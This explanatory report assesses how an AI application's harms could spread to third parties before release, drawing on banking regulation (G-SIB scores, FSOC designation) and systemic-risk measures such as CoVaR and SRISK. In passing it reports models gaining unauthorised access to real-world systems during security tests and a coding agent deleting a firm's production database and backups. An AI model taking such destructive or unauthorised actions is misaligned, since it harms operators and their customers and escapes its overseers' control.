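# Estimating whether an AI application's harms will spread beyond its users before it is deployed

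## What is spillover, and why is it hard to judge before release?

An AI application is a product or service that uses an AI model, such as a large language model, for a particular purpose. Examples include a chatbot that answers an insurer's customers, a program that screens job applicants, and an agent that pays bills. Many applications can run on one model. All of them sometimes go wrong, and often the harm is limited to the people who chose to use them, as when a student trusts a bad summary and gets a bad mark. Other applications can harm people who have never used them, and a few could cause further failures among organisations that have no dealings with the vendor.

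Regulators and AI laboratories would like to tell these cases apart before release, because that is when they decide how much testing to demand and how many customers to admit at first. They have to estimate because there is no deployment history yet, meaning the record of real use, faults and effects that builds up once people rely on a product. Financial supervisors face a similar task with banks, and network scientists have built models of how failures spread. AI law has mostly relied on quicker measures, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the number of people who use a service.

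A third party is a person or organisation that an application affects but that does not use it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports, distinguishes a system's developer from its deployer and its users. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. To trace harm outwards, it is simplest to count both the insurer and its customers as users, and everyone else the chatbot affects as a third party. Many third parties appear in Hoffmann's cases. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants would reoffend, which made the defendants third parties. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

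Spillover is harm to third parties. A cascade is spillover in which one failure causes further failures. COMPAS produced spillover without a cascade, because one defendant's unfair sentence did not cause another's.

### Harm that adds up and harm that spreads

Harm cascades when the damage to one party depends on what has already happened to others. Harm can be large in total without doing this. Suppose a translation app makes one embarrassing mistake for every thousand users. With a hundred times the users it does a hundred times the damage, but each mistake leads to no further harm, and a regulator could work out the total from a modest sample. When harm does spread, a sample of isolated users would miss how damage to one party affects others.

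Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems (the EU's AI Act has a definition of its own, which they think too narrow). They drew out four dimensions:

- the scale and scope of the harm;
- whether it is a simple sum of individual harms or a collective one, such as the collapse of an institution's function;
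- whether anyone can reverse it;
- complexity, meaning the connections through which a failure travels and which make its course partly unpredictable.

They apply these to false statements by language models. A wrong birthday is a local problem. They argue that even the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to child murder may not be systemic if such cases remain rare. The risk becomes systemic when falsehoods are common enough to erode trust in the information that courts and voters rely on.

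Scale, collective harm and irreversibility describe how bad the outcome is, while complexity describes how it comes about. Complexity therefore distinguishes a cascade, in which one failure causes another, from a large number of separate harms. An application could do vast and permanent damage to its own users without a cascade. Under Helbing's definition, which Hacker and colleagues reproduce, the failures in a systemic risk are statistically interdependent, whereas ordinary failures are independent.

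*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components, because it arises from their interaction. A laboratory that tests an application by itself, however thoroughly, is testing only one component, so it cannot deduce the emergent behaviour of the system the application will become part of.

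### Four routes to outsiders

Harm spreads beyond users most directly when the application itself acts on an outsider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. Even a routine purchase can affect outsiders. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a purchasing agent that places an order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, and perhaps the safety of workers who will handle the goods, though none of these people authorised it. Direct action can also happen before release. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during pre-deployment security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026),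 a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Many users can also fail together because they share a component, usually the model, which is called common failure. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and late on a Friday the company switched them off for every customer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The models had not broken down, but firms using one of them to find security flaws all lost it at once. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported frustration among those firms and warnings that such restrictions slow down repairs, but it did not report any damage to the firms' own clients. The case therefore shows how suddenly a common failure can happen, but not how far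 its effects can spread.

Buying from several vendors reduces shared errors less than one might hope. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats company and design labels as weak signs of independence. These results concern wrong answers, and using several vendors can still limit the effect of an outage, since customers of one vendor can carry on when another's servers go down.

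When a user fails, people who depend on that user may be harmed too. PocketOS sells software to car-rental firms. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted its production database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and a 30-hour outage followed. PocketOS's founder said, as TechRound reported, that customers turned up for their cars and nobody could match them with a booking. The harm reached those customers through PocketOS and then the rental firm.

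The best-measured case of this kind is a 2025 cyber attack, not involving AI, that shut the assembly lines of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate that the attack did about £1.9 billion of damage and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. Delayed payments were part of the harm. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), the company told suppliers that it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was working through a backlog of payments to them.

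The remaining route is that markets and people adapt to an application in ways that hurt those who do not use it, even if nothing fails. In April 2023 the labour platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes cover letters tailored to the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 per cent, and that it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so they gave all of them less weight, and newcomers who wrote their own letters lost a way to stand out. Employers also relied more on reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

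The loss of the signal is well supported, but the size of the resulting harm is less certain. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. But Cui and colleagues studied what happened after the actual launch and found no change in total hiring or in wages.

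### An invented example: a payment agent for hospitals

This example and its numbers are invented. A country has 1,000 hospitals and 5,000 suppliers of drugs, linen, food and equipment. Each hospital pays 50 suppliers, so each supplier has 10 hospital customers. A software company is about to launch an AI agent that checks invoices and releases payments. The company expects 200 hospitals to use the agent in the first year. The agent runs on a model that the company licenses from another firm. A supplier stops deliveries if three or more of its customers stop paying.

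The hospitals that buy the agent are the users here. The suppliers, the patients and the 800 hospitals that do not buy it are third parties. Harm could spread by all four routes. The agent could send money to the wrong account. A fault in the licensed model could halt payments at every hospital that uses it. An unpaid supplier could stop delivering, which might leave wards short at a hospital that never bought the agent. Suppliers might also start to distrust automated payers and ask every hospital for cash in advance.

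### The chance of failure and the harm from failure

People commonly use "risk" for a mixture of how likely a bad event is and how bad it would be. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms deploy AI, separates the two. It writes the total damage to society from a security breach as (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the breach, *L* is the firm's own loss, and *e* is the extra loss to outsiders for each unit that the firm loses. If the breach happened, outsiders would lose *e* × *L*.

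Spillover potential is a quantity of that sort. It is how much harm would reach third parties if the application failed or misbehaved, whatever the odds of its doing so. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, makes the same choice when it scores banks on the impact of their failure. (The formula is too simple for a cascade, because it holds *e* fixed, whereas the loss to a hospital's suppliers depends on how many other hospitals have stopped paying.)

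There are two reasons to leave the odds out. First, multiplying the odds of a failure by the harm it would do hides a difference that matters for policy. A chatbot that causes outsiders trivial annoyance every day and a payment agent that stops hospital deliveries once in twenty years might have the same expected harm. But the chatbot needs debugging, while the payment agent needs a manual fallback and perhaps a limit on how many hospitals may depend on it. Second, failures can come from anywhere. No test of Anthropic's models could have yielded a probability for the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, but anyone could have asked beforehand what customers would do if the models suddenly became unavailable.

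The separation is not complete. "If the application failed" could mean that one hospital's payments pause for an afternoon or that payments stop for a month at every hospital using the agent, and which is more likely is again a question about odds. An estimate of spillover potential therefore means little unless it specifies how many users are affected, for how long, and whether the agent stops paying or pays wrongly.

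### What the vendor knows before release

Some of what the estimate needs is on the vendor's desk already. The design is finished and the underlying model chosen. The vendor has set the agent's permissions, which fix what it can do without asking anybody, and the sales staff have a list of planned customers. Most of the rest will emerge only in use. For the payment agent the position is roughly this:

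| | Known before release | Unknown before release |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Which hospitals the company plans to sell to | How many will buy, how soon, and how heavily they will rely on the agent |
| Connections | Which accounts and payment systems the agent may use | Which suppliers the adopting hospitals share |
| Faults | The agent's design, its test results and the model it runs on | How often it fails in real use, and whether it fails everywhere at once |
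| Responses | What the contracts oblige hospitals and suppliers to do | Whether staff go back to paying by hand, and whether suppliers wait |

Adoption alone can be hard to predict. Cui and colleagues report that 64.6 per cent of eligible workers on Freelancer.com tried the letter-writing tool at least once, but the tool produced only 16.8 per cent of all letters. Either figure might count as "adoption" in a forecast, and the platform could observe neither until after the launch. The hospital example also makes the problem easier by giving the number of non-payers at which a supplier stops delivering, which a real vendor would have to guess.

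David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, called the general form of this difficulty the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young and still easy to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the smog. By the time everyone could see the smog, other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too.

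The late half of the dilemma still applies to software, even though a vendor can withdraw a model in an evening, as Anthropic did. Once 200 hospitals have closed the offices that used to pay invoices by hand, switching off the agent would be quick but very expensive, because payments would fail at all of them at the same time.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives open. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that following this advice requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as the 1908 example suggests. He notes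 that people in 1990 could not forecast everything that would follow from the electric car, but they could forecast far more than their predecessors could about the first cars. He thinks reliable prediction is possible to some degree for most technologies.

That seems right for the payment agent. The agent is new, but hospitals have paid late before, and suppliers have cut off customers who did not pay. Before the agent releases its first payment, a regulator could look up what happened in those cases.

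## How do financial regulators designate firms whose failure would spread?

Designation is an official finding that a firm could cause system-wide harm, and it brings extra duties. Since 2011, banking supervisors have published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. They score the world's largest banks and designate those above a cut-off as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital. In the United States, a council can also designate insurers and other non-bank financial companies. It decides case by case, without a scoring formula.

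### From a balance sheet to a score

The scoring rules are in the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2021), a chapter of its international standards. (A 2023 version of the Basel Committee's *SCO40*, with technical amendments, replaces it on 1 January 2027.) Five categories count for 20 per cent each:

- size, meaning the bank's total loans and other exposures;
- interconnectedness, its dealings with other financial firms;
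- substitutability, its share of services that customers would struggle to replace, such as payments;
- complexity, which makes a failed bank slower and costlier to wind up;
- cross-jurisdictional activity, its business outside its home country.

Thirteen indicators measure these categories. For each one, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks and multiply by 10,000 to get a result in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total gets 300. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, last year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add.

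The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) include a hypothetical bank with these figures:

| Category | Indicator | Bank (€bn) | Whole sample (€bn) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,000 | 80,000 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 300 | 10,000 | 300 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 100 | 8,000 | 125 |
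| | Securities the bank has issued | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Payments | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| | Assets in custody | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | Underwriting | 5 | 5,000 | 10 |
| | Trading volume: bonds | 4,000 | 400,000 | 100 |
| | Trading volume: shares and other securities | 9,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives | 30,000 | 800,000 | 375 |
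| | Securities held for trading or sale | 200 | 5,000 | 400 |
| | Level 3 assets | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Foreign claims | 150 | 20,000 | 75 |
| | Foreign liabilities | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |

Assets in custody are securities that the bank holds for clients. Level 3 assets have no observable market price, so the bank estimates their value itself. The two rows for trading volume make up a single indicator, whose score is their average, 200.

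The next step is to average the indicators within each category. The average is a simple one except in substitutability, where payments and custody count for a third each and underwriting and trading for a sixth each. The hypothetical bank gets 250 for size, 208.33 for interconnectedness, 868.33 for substitutability, 391.67 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-jurisdictional activity. The Committee caps substitutability at 500, so the final score is

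(250 + 208.33 + 500 + 391.67 + 62.5) ÷ 5 = 282.5,

which rounds to 283. The cut-off is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB.

The Committee sorts banks above the cut-off into "buckets" 100 points wide. Each bucket carries a surcharge, set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). The bank must hold that much extra common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A score of 283 falls in the second bucket, where the surcharge is 1.5 per cent. A bank with that score and €800 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €12 billion of equity.

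The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, publishes the results. Its list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). A longer report in Chinese, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), gives the members of the upper buckets:

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
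|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, among them Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Wells Fargo |

The Committee keeps the top bucket empty so that even the highest-scoring bank has a reason not to grow into it. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5 per cent.

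### What the arithmetic leaves out

Without the cap, the hypothetical bank would score 356 instead of 283 and fall in the third bucket. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. But a bank above the cap can expand in those services without raising its score. The hypothetical bank could also halve its custody business and still score 283. This is a drawback in a measure of spillover, because other firms depend very directly on payments and custody.

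Every score is also relative to the sample's total. If all the banks in the sample doubled all their exposures, no score would change, although a failure might do far more damage. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* puts the sample's total exposures at €104.3 trillion at the end of 2023 and €112.3 trillion a year later, so a bank that stayed at €2 trillion would have seen its size score drop from 192 to 178. For the same reason, when one bank corrects an error in its data, every other bank's score changes slightly. The method can rank banks, but it does not estimate in euros what outsiders would lose if a bank failed.

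The score also does not trace where the losses would go. Two banks that have each lent €300 billion to other financial firms get the same score for that lending, even if one has spread the money over hundreds of sound borrowers and the other has lent it to three weak ones. Similarly, in the hospital example, the total the hospitals owe would not show which suppliers they share.

Some of the categories depend on disputable definitions, such as what counts as foreign. Mok (2026) reports that a special European treatment halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border activity, and that a Basel consultation could make such treatment permanent (*EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*).

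### Why the Committee measures impact and avoids models

Like spillover potential, the G-SIB score reflects how much would be lost if a bank failed (loss given default), not how likely it is to fail (probability of default). The Committee reasons that a bank deciding how much risk to take considers its own losses and ignores those of others, so the surcharge is meant to make failure less likely at the banks where others stand to lose most. Including the odds of failure in the score would partly defeat this purpose, because a bank that built up its capital would look safer, its score would fall, and it could then run the capital down again.

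The Basel Committee could instead have used a statistical model to estimate how much each bank adds to the whole system's risk. In a footnote to the December 2019 version of *SCO40 Global systemically important banks*, it explained that it was reluctant to do so because such models were "at a very early stage of development", their results might not be robust, and they could miss some of the ways in which a bank matters. The current text drops the footnote but still describes indicators as more robust than the available models.

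Another advantage of indicators is that banks can check them. The Committee publishes the cut-offs, the sample totals and each bank's figures, so a bank can work out how selling a business would change its surcharge. But the method relies heavily on convention. The equal weights, for example, are a simple rule, not a measurement of how much each category contributes to a crisis.

Supervisors can override the score, including by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off, but the Committee wants overrides to be rare. An override must rest on documented evidence about the bank's impact, such as a major restructuring that the indicators have not picked up. Supervisors may not argue that the bank is unlikely to fail, or that its home country is good at winding up failed banks. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it, while the reverse is true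 for foreign supervisors. The Committee's explanation is that it sets minimum standards, but the rule also guards against supervisors who favour their own banks. The FSB and the national authorities make the final decision, in consultation with the Committee.

### The American council and its two tests

Some of the most dangerous failures of 2008 happened outside ordinary banking. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue because it had sold protection against bond defaults to banks around the world. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which applies stricter standards, if two-thirds of the Council's voting members agree, including the chair. The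 power covers only companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets in financial activities.

The Act provides two tests, and a company needs to meet only one. The first is whether "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second is whether the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could do so. The second test can therefore cover a financially healthy company whose ordinary business endangers others, a possibility that the G-SIB score does not account for. The Act lists ten considerations, including leverage and the company's importance as a source of credit, and lets the Council add others. It sets no weights or cut-off.

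The Council designated four companies, all under the first test. AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, came first in July 2013, followed by the insurers Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. The Council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company sold much of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. MetLife challenged its designation in court.

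### The MetLife ruling

The Council's 2012 guidance on how it would use its power grouped the evidence into six categories. The Council would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability to judge how much damage a company's distress would do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. When it assessed MetLife, the Council assumed that the company was in distress and asked what would follow, much as the Basel Committee does with banks.

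Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation in March 2016, in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found that the Council had abandoned the vulnerability half of its own guidance without admitting it or explaining why, and had assumed large losses to MetLife's trading partners without properly estimating them. The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted unreasonably by ignoring costs, and Collyer applied the same reasoning.

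The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court has ruled on these points. The ruling on vulnerability is narrow because Collyer held the Council to a promise in its own guidance, which the Council could still change openly. The objection about costs is harder to avoid because it rests on a general duty of American agencies to make reasoned decisions.

### Guidance that changes with the government

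The Council has since rewritten its guidance twice, in December 2019 under President Trump and in November 2023 under President Biden. The two versions differ on three matters:

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of distress | The Council assesses how likely the company is to get into distress | The Council presumes distress and assesses what would follow |
| Costs and benefits | The Council designates only if the expected benefits justify the expected costs | The Council need not carry out a cost-benefit analysis first |
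| Activities or firms | The Council works with the regulators of a risky activity first, and names a firm only if that falls short | Neither approach has priority |

In March 2026 the Council proposed new guidance that would move back towards the 2019 approach. The 2023 guidance applies until the Council votes to adopt the proposal.

The proposal differs most from the Basel method in considering how likely a company is to fail. The case for doing so is that designation is a heavy burden, and it seems wasteful to impose it on a company that is very unlikely to fail. But regulators are poor at predicting which firms will fail, and by the time distress looks likely, it may be too late for closer supervision to help. A public finding that a company is likely to get into trouble could also frighten its lenders into withdrawing their money. Four former officials, Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner,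 Jacob Lew and Janet Yellen, objected to the draft of the 2019 guidance because they thought it would leave the Council unable to act before risks had built up.

The costs of designation, such as extra capital and compliance staff, are fairly easy to count, but the benefit is a smaller chance of a rare disaster, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a crisis would cost $1 trillion. Designation is worth $1 billion a year if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point, but only $100 million if it lowers it by a hundredth of a point. The record of past crises is too short to show which estimate is right, yet the difference could decide whether the Council may act. The Council could more easily meet a duty to describe the costs and weigh them roughly, which is closer to what Collyer asked for, than a duty to show that the benefits are larger.

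### Regulating an activity or naming a firm

The remaining disagreement is over whether to regulate firms or activities. An entity-based approach, such as the G-SIB surcharge, puts extra duties on named firms, whatever they do. An activity-based approach applies the same rule to everyone, large or small, who does a certain thing. For example, every money market fund must hold a minimum of easily sold assets.

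Supporters of regulating activities first can point to 2008, when investors rushed to withdraw money from many money market funds within days. Regulating only the largest fund would not have prevented that. Designating one firm can also push risky business to rivals without the extra duties, and it may lead investors to expect the government to rescue the designated firm.

In the United States, however, the Council has little power over activities. It can recommend a rule, but the responsible regulator may decline to adopt it, and some activities, such as insurance, are regulated mainly by the states. Addressing activities first can therefore delay a firm's designation. Yellen, as Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that designation under the 2019 procedure could take six years. An activity rule can also miss a firm that is dangerous because it combines many activities that are each tolerable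 alone. AIG sold ordinary insurance as well as the contracts that brought it down.

A regulator can write activity rules without knowing which firm will become important, an advantage that matters more for a product nobody has used yet than it does in banking. In the hospital example, the regulator could require any software that releases hospital payments to leave staff able to pay by hand within a day. The rule would apply from the first hospital that bought the agent. However, it would not reveal that two competing payment agents ran on the same model and could stop together. Somebody would have to look at the firm that supplies the model to find that out.

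### What a new AI application lacks

The G-SIB score would be easy to calculate for the payment agent. The country's 1,000 hospitals each pay 50 suppliers, so there are 50,000 payment relationships. If 200 hospitals bought the agent, it would handle 10,000 of them, or 20 per cent, for a score of 2,000 on that indicator. But the 20 per cent is a sales forecast. The figure before launch is zero, and if only 50 hospitals bought the agent, the score would be 500. A bank, by contrast, reports amounts that already exist. Many of them come from accounts that outside auditors examine, and the Committee expects banks to check every item before submitting it.

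The score also depends on which peer group's total is used as the denominator. If the peer group includes every way hospitals pay their suppliers, the agent's expected share is 20 per cent. If it includes only AI payment agents, and this is the first, the share is 100 per cent and the score is 10,000. The formula does not determine which peer group is right. This is less of a problem for banks, because the 75 largest are in broadly the same business and report under common definitions. The cut-off of 130 would not carry over either, since the Committee chose it for a particular population of banks.

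Banks also change slowly enough for a slow procedure to work. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) contained the same 29 banks as the 2024 list, and the 2026 list has them again. BNP Paribas (2026) announced in November 2026 that it had moved up a bucket based on its figures for the end of 2025, and that the higher surcharge would apply from January 2028. On that timetable, the first year-end figures for a payment agent launched in early 2027 would be from that December, and its first extra duties would apply from January 2030, when hundreds of hospitals might already depend on it.

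The Committee also used years of reports to correct its method. It had to run the formula on three years of data from real banks before it discovered that the substitutability category was distorting the scores. In 2018 it added trading volume as an indicator and changed the weights within that category. The designers of a score for AI applications would probably make similar mistakes, but they would have no data for finding them before the first release.

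## Have the financial measures picked out the right firms?

After the 2008 crisis, economists built several statistical models, mostly from share prices, and tested them on past crises. The Basel Committee passed over such models as immature, but the tests are about the best evidence available on whether anyone can tell in advance which firms' failures will spread.

### Three measures built on share prices

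The usual measure of one firm's risk is value at risk (VaR), which counts only that firm's own losses. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 5 per cent level is €1 billion, it should lose more than that in only one week out of 20.

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, extended it to the whole financial system. They estimate the system's VaR twice, once for weeks in which a particular bank is in distress (its own losses have reached its VaR) and once for that bank's ordinary weeks. The difference is the bank's ΔCoVaR:

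ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank is in distress − system's VaR when the bank is in its median state.

Suppose the financial system has a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than 3 per cent in an ordinary week for the bank, and the same chance of losing more than 8 per cent in a week when the bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then 5 percentage points. Multiplying this by the market value of the bank's shares gives an amount of money that reflects the bank's size.

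In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) instead ask how a bank does when the whole market is in trouble. Their marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the bank's average loss on the market's worst 5 per cent of days, or about 12 days in a year of trading.

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle devised, converts that kind of loss into the amount of capital a bank would lack after a crash. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2017), in *Back to the Future*, give the formula as

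SRISK = *k* × *D* − (1 − *k*) × *W* × (1 − MES),

where *D* is the bank's debt, *W* is the market value of its shares and *k* is the fraction of its assets that it ought to hold as equity. MES here means the expected fall in the bank's shares if the market drops by more than some set amount. Take a bank with €920 billion of debt and shares worth €80 billion, let *k* be 8 per cent, and suppose its shares would halve in a crash. It would be left with €40 billion of equity and €960 billion of assets. It ought to have €76.8 billion of equity, so its SRISK is €36.8 billion.

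None of these measures shows that one firm's trouble causes another's. Two banks that lend to the same property developers will do badly in the same weeks even if they have no dealings with each other, and both may have a high ΔCoVaR. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that their measure is not causal. MES and SRISK are even less direct measures of spillover, because they measure how much a bank would suffer in a crisis. They measure harm to others only if one accepts Acharya and colleagues' theory that the economy suffers when banks as a group are short of capital, so that each bank's shortfall adds to the damage. Acharya and colleagues also object that CoVaR can rate two firms as equally dangerous if they are equally correlated with the market, even when one has far more volatile shares.

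All three measures require past prices. Adrian and Brunnermeier, for example, used weekly share returns from 1971 to 2013. The hospital payment agent has no shares of its own. If its vendor is listed, the share price reflects everything the vendor sells, and no past price could show how investors would react if the agent failed.

### Tests on the crisis of 2007–09

Acharya and colleagues compared their measure with three outcomes for large financial firms: the capital shortfalls that American regulators found in stress tests in spring 2009, the fall in the firms' share prices, and the rise in the cost of insuring their debt against default. MES and leverage (debt relative to equity) together helped explain which firms did badly. A firm's own volatility and its losses on its own worst days explained little.

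This is a respectable result, but the paper first appeared in March 2010, when its authors knew which crisis they had to explain. All three outcomes are also harms that the firms suffered, rather than harms they did to others.

Risk tends to build up in calm periods, when prices hardly move, so a measure based on current prices can be lowest while risk is growing. To look further ahead, Adrian and Brunnermeier constructed a "forward" ΔCoVaR, which predicts a bank's future ΔCoVaR from its size, leverage and reliance on short-term borrowing, and from general market conditions. Using data up to the end of 2006, it predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen in the crisis.

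Predicting from characteristics is attractive for a product with no record, but Adrian and Brunnermeier needed decades of prices to learn which characteristics of a firm mattered. They also predicted another value of their own statistic, ΔCoVaR, so their test doesn't show whether banks with a high ΔCoVaR do more damage.

### Eight old bank runs

Brownlees and three colleagues ran a tougher test, using data from New York between 1866 and 1933. One of the four had helped to invent SRISK, but nobody could have designed these measures to fit the panic of 1873. They collected balance sheets that banks had published in newspapers and share prices from a financial weekly, which gave them usable data on 92 institutions.

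The United States had no federal deposit insurance then, and depositors ran from banks that they expected to fail. Brownlees and colleagues used those withdrawals to judge the measures. They calculated each bank's ΔCoVaR and SRISK one, three and six months before each of eight panics, using only earlier data, and then compared the rankings with the amounts that depositors withdrew. The table shows how well four rankings made six months ahead matched the ranking by lost deposits. A perfect match would be 1, and 0 means no relationship. (The signs are reversed from the original, where a good match is negative.)

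| Panic | Banks | CoVaR | SRISK | Size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 58 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| 1884 | 52 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1890 | 64 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 1893 | 62 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1907 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1914 | 44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1921 | 34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1931 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

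SRISK picked out the right firms better than CoVaR did in six of the eight panics. Leverage, which regulators watch closely, was nearly useless by itself. Firm size did about as well as CoVaR, though it is a simpler measure.

Size did well partly because the study ranks banks by dollars withdrawn, so a huge bank that lost a tenth of its deposits can rank above a small one that lost half. Brownlees and colleagues therefore pooled the panics in a regression that controlled for size, leverage, volatility and other standard measures. SRISK still predicted which banks would lose deposits, but CoVaR mostly stopped doing so once the regression included the bank's own VaR. The best-fitting version, with SRISK and all the other measures, explained between 27 and 37 per cent of the variation in losses, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

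The measures can still be badly wrong about a bank. In 1884 the Metropolitan National Bank lost more than any other bank and had to suspend payments, which set off runs on banks along the east coast. It had ranked 17th on SRISK, though third on CoVaR. In 1914, by contrast, National City Bank ranked first on both measures and went on to suffer 26 per cent of all the deposit losses.

### The right order but the wrong amounts

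SRISK is a forecast in dollars, so Brownlees and colleagues could also check the amounts. In every panic except that of 1873, banks with larger predicted shortfalls tended to have larger actual ones. But an extra dollar of predicted shortfall typically went with about two dollars of actual shortfall, and the ratio was close to one only in 1931.

This is partly because SRISK had been set to assume a fall of more than 10 per cent in bank shares, and a real panic may be worse or milder than that. Estimating an amount requires first guessing how severe the crisis will be.

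A measure can have good discrimination (it puts the cases in the right order) and still mislead about how much harm to expect. Probabilities can likewise be in the right order but poorly calibrated. They are well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. If a measure gives three banks chances of 10, 20 and 40 per cent of setting off a crisis, and the true chances are 1, 2 and 4 per cent, it ranks the banks perfectly but every probability is ten times too high.

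How accurate a measure must be depends on the decision. A regulator with time to examine only one of two hospital products just needs to rank them correctly. But a regulator setting up an emergency fund to keep unpaid suppliers delivering needs to estimate how many will go unpaid, because a fund big enough for 100 suppliers is too small if 200 go unpaid.

### Which bank, but not when

Predicting the date of a crisis proved harder than ranking banks. Brownlees and colleagues added up the measures for the whole New York system and found that increases came before a general fall in deposits, but using them improved the forecasts only slightly. In economic expansions, neither measure had any real predictive power for single banks or for the system. The published version of the study, *Back to the future* (2020), calls the aggregate measures "only somewhat effective at predicting financial crises".

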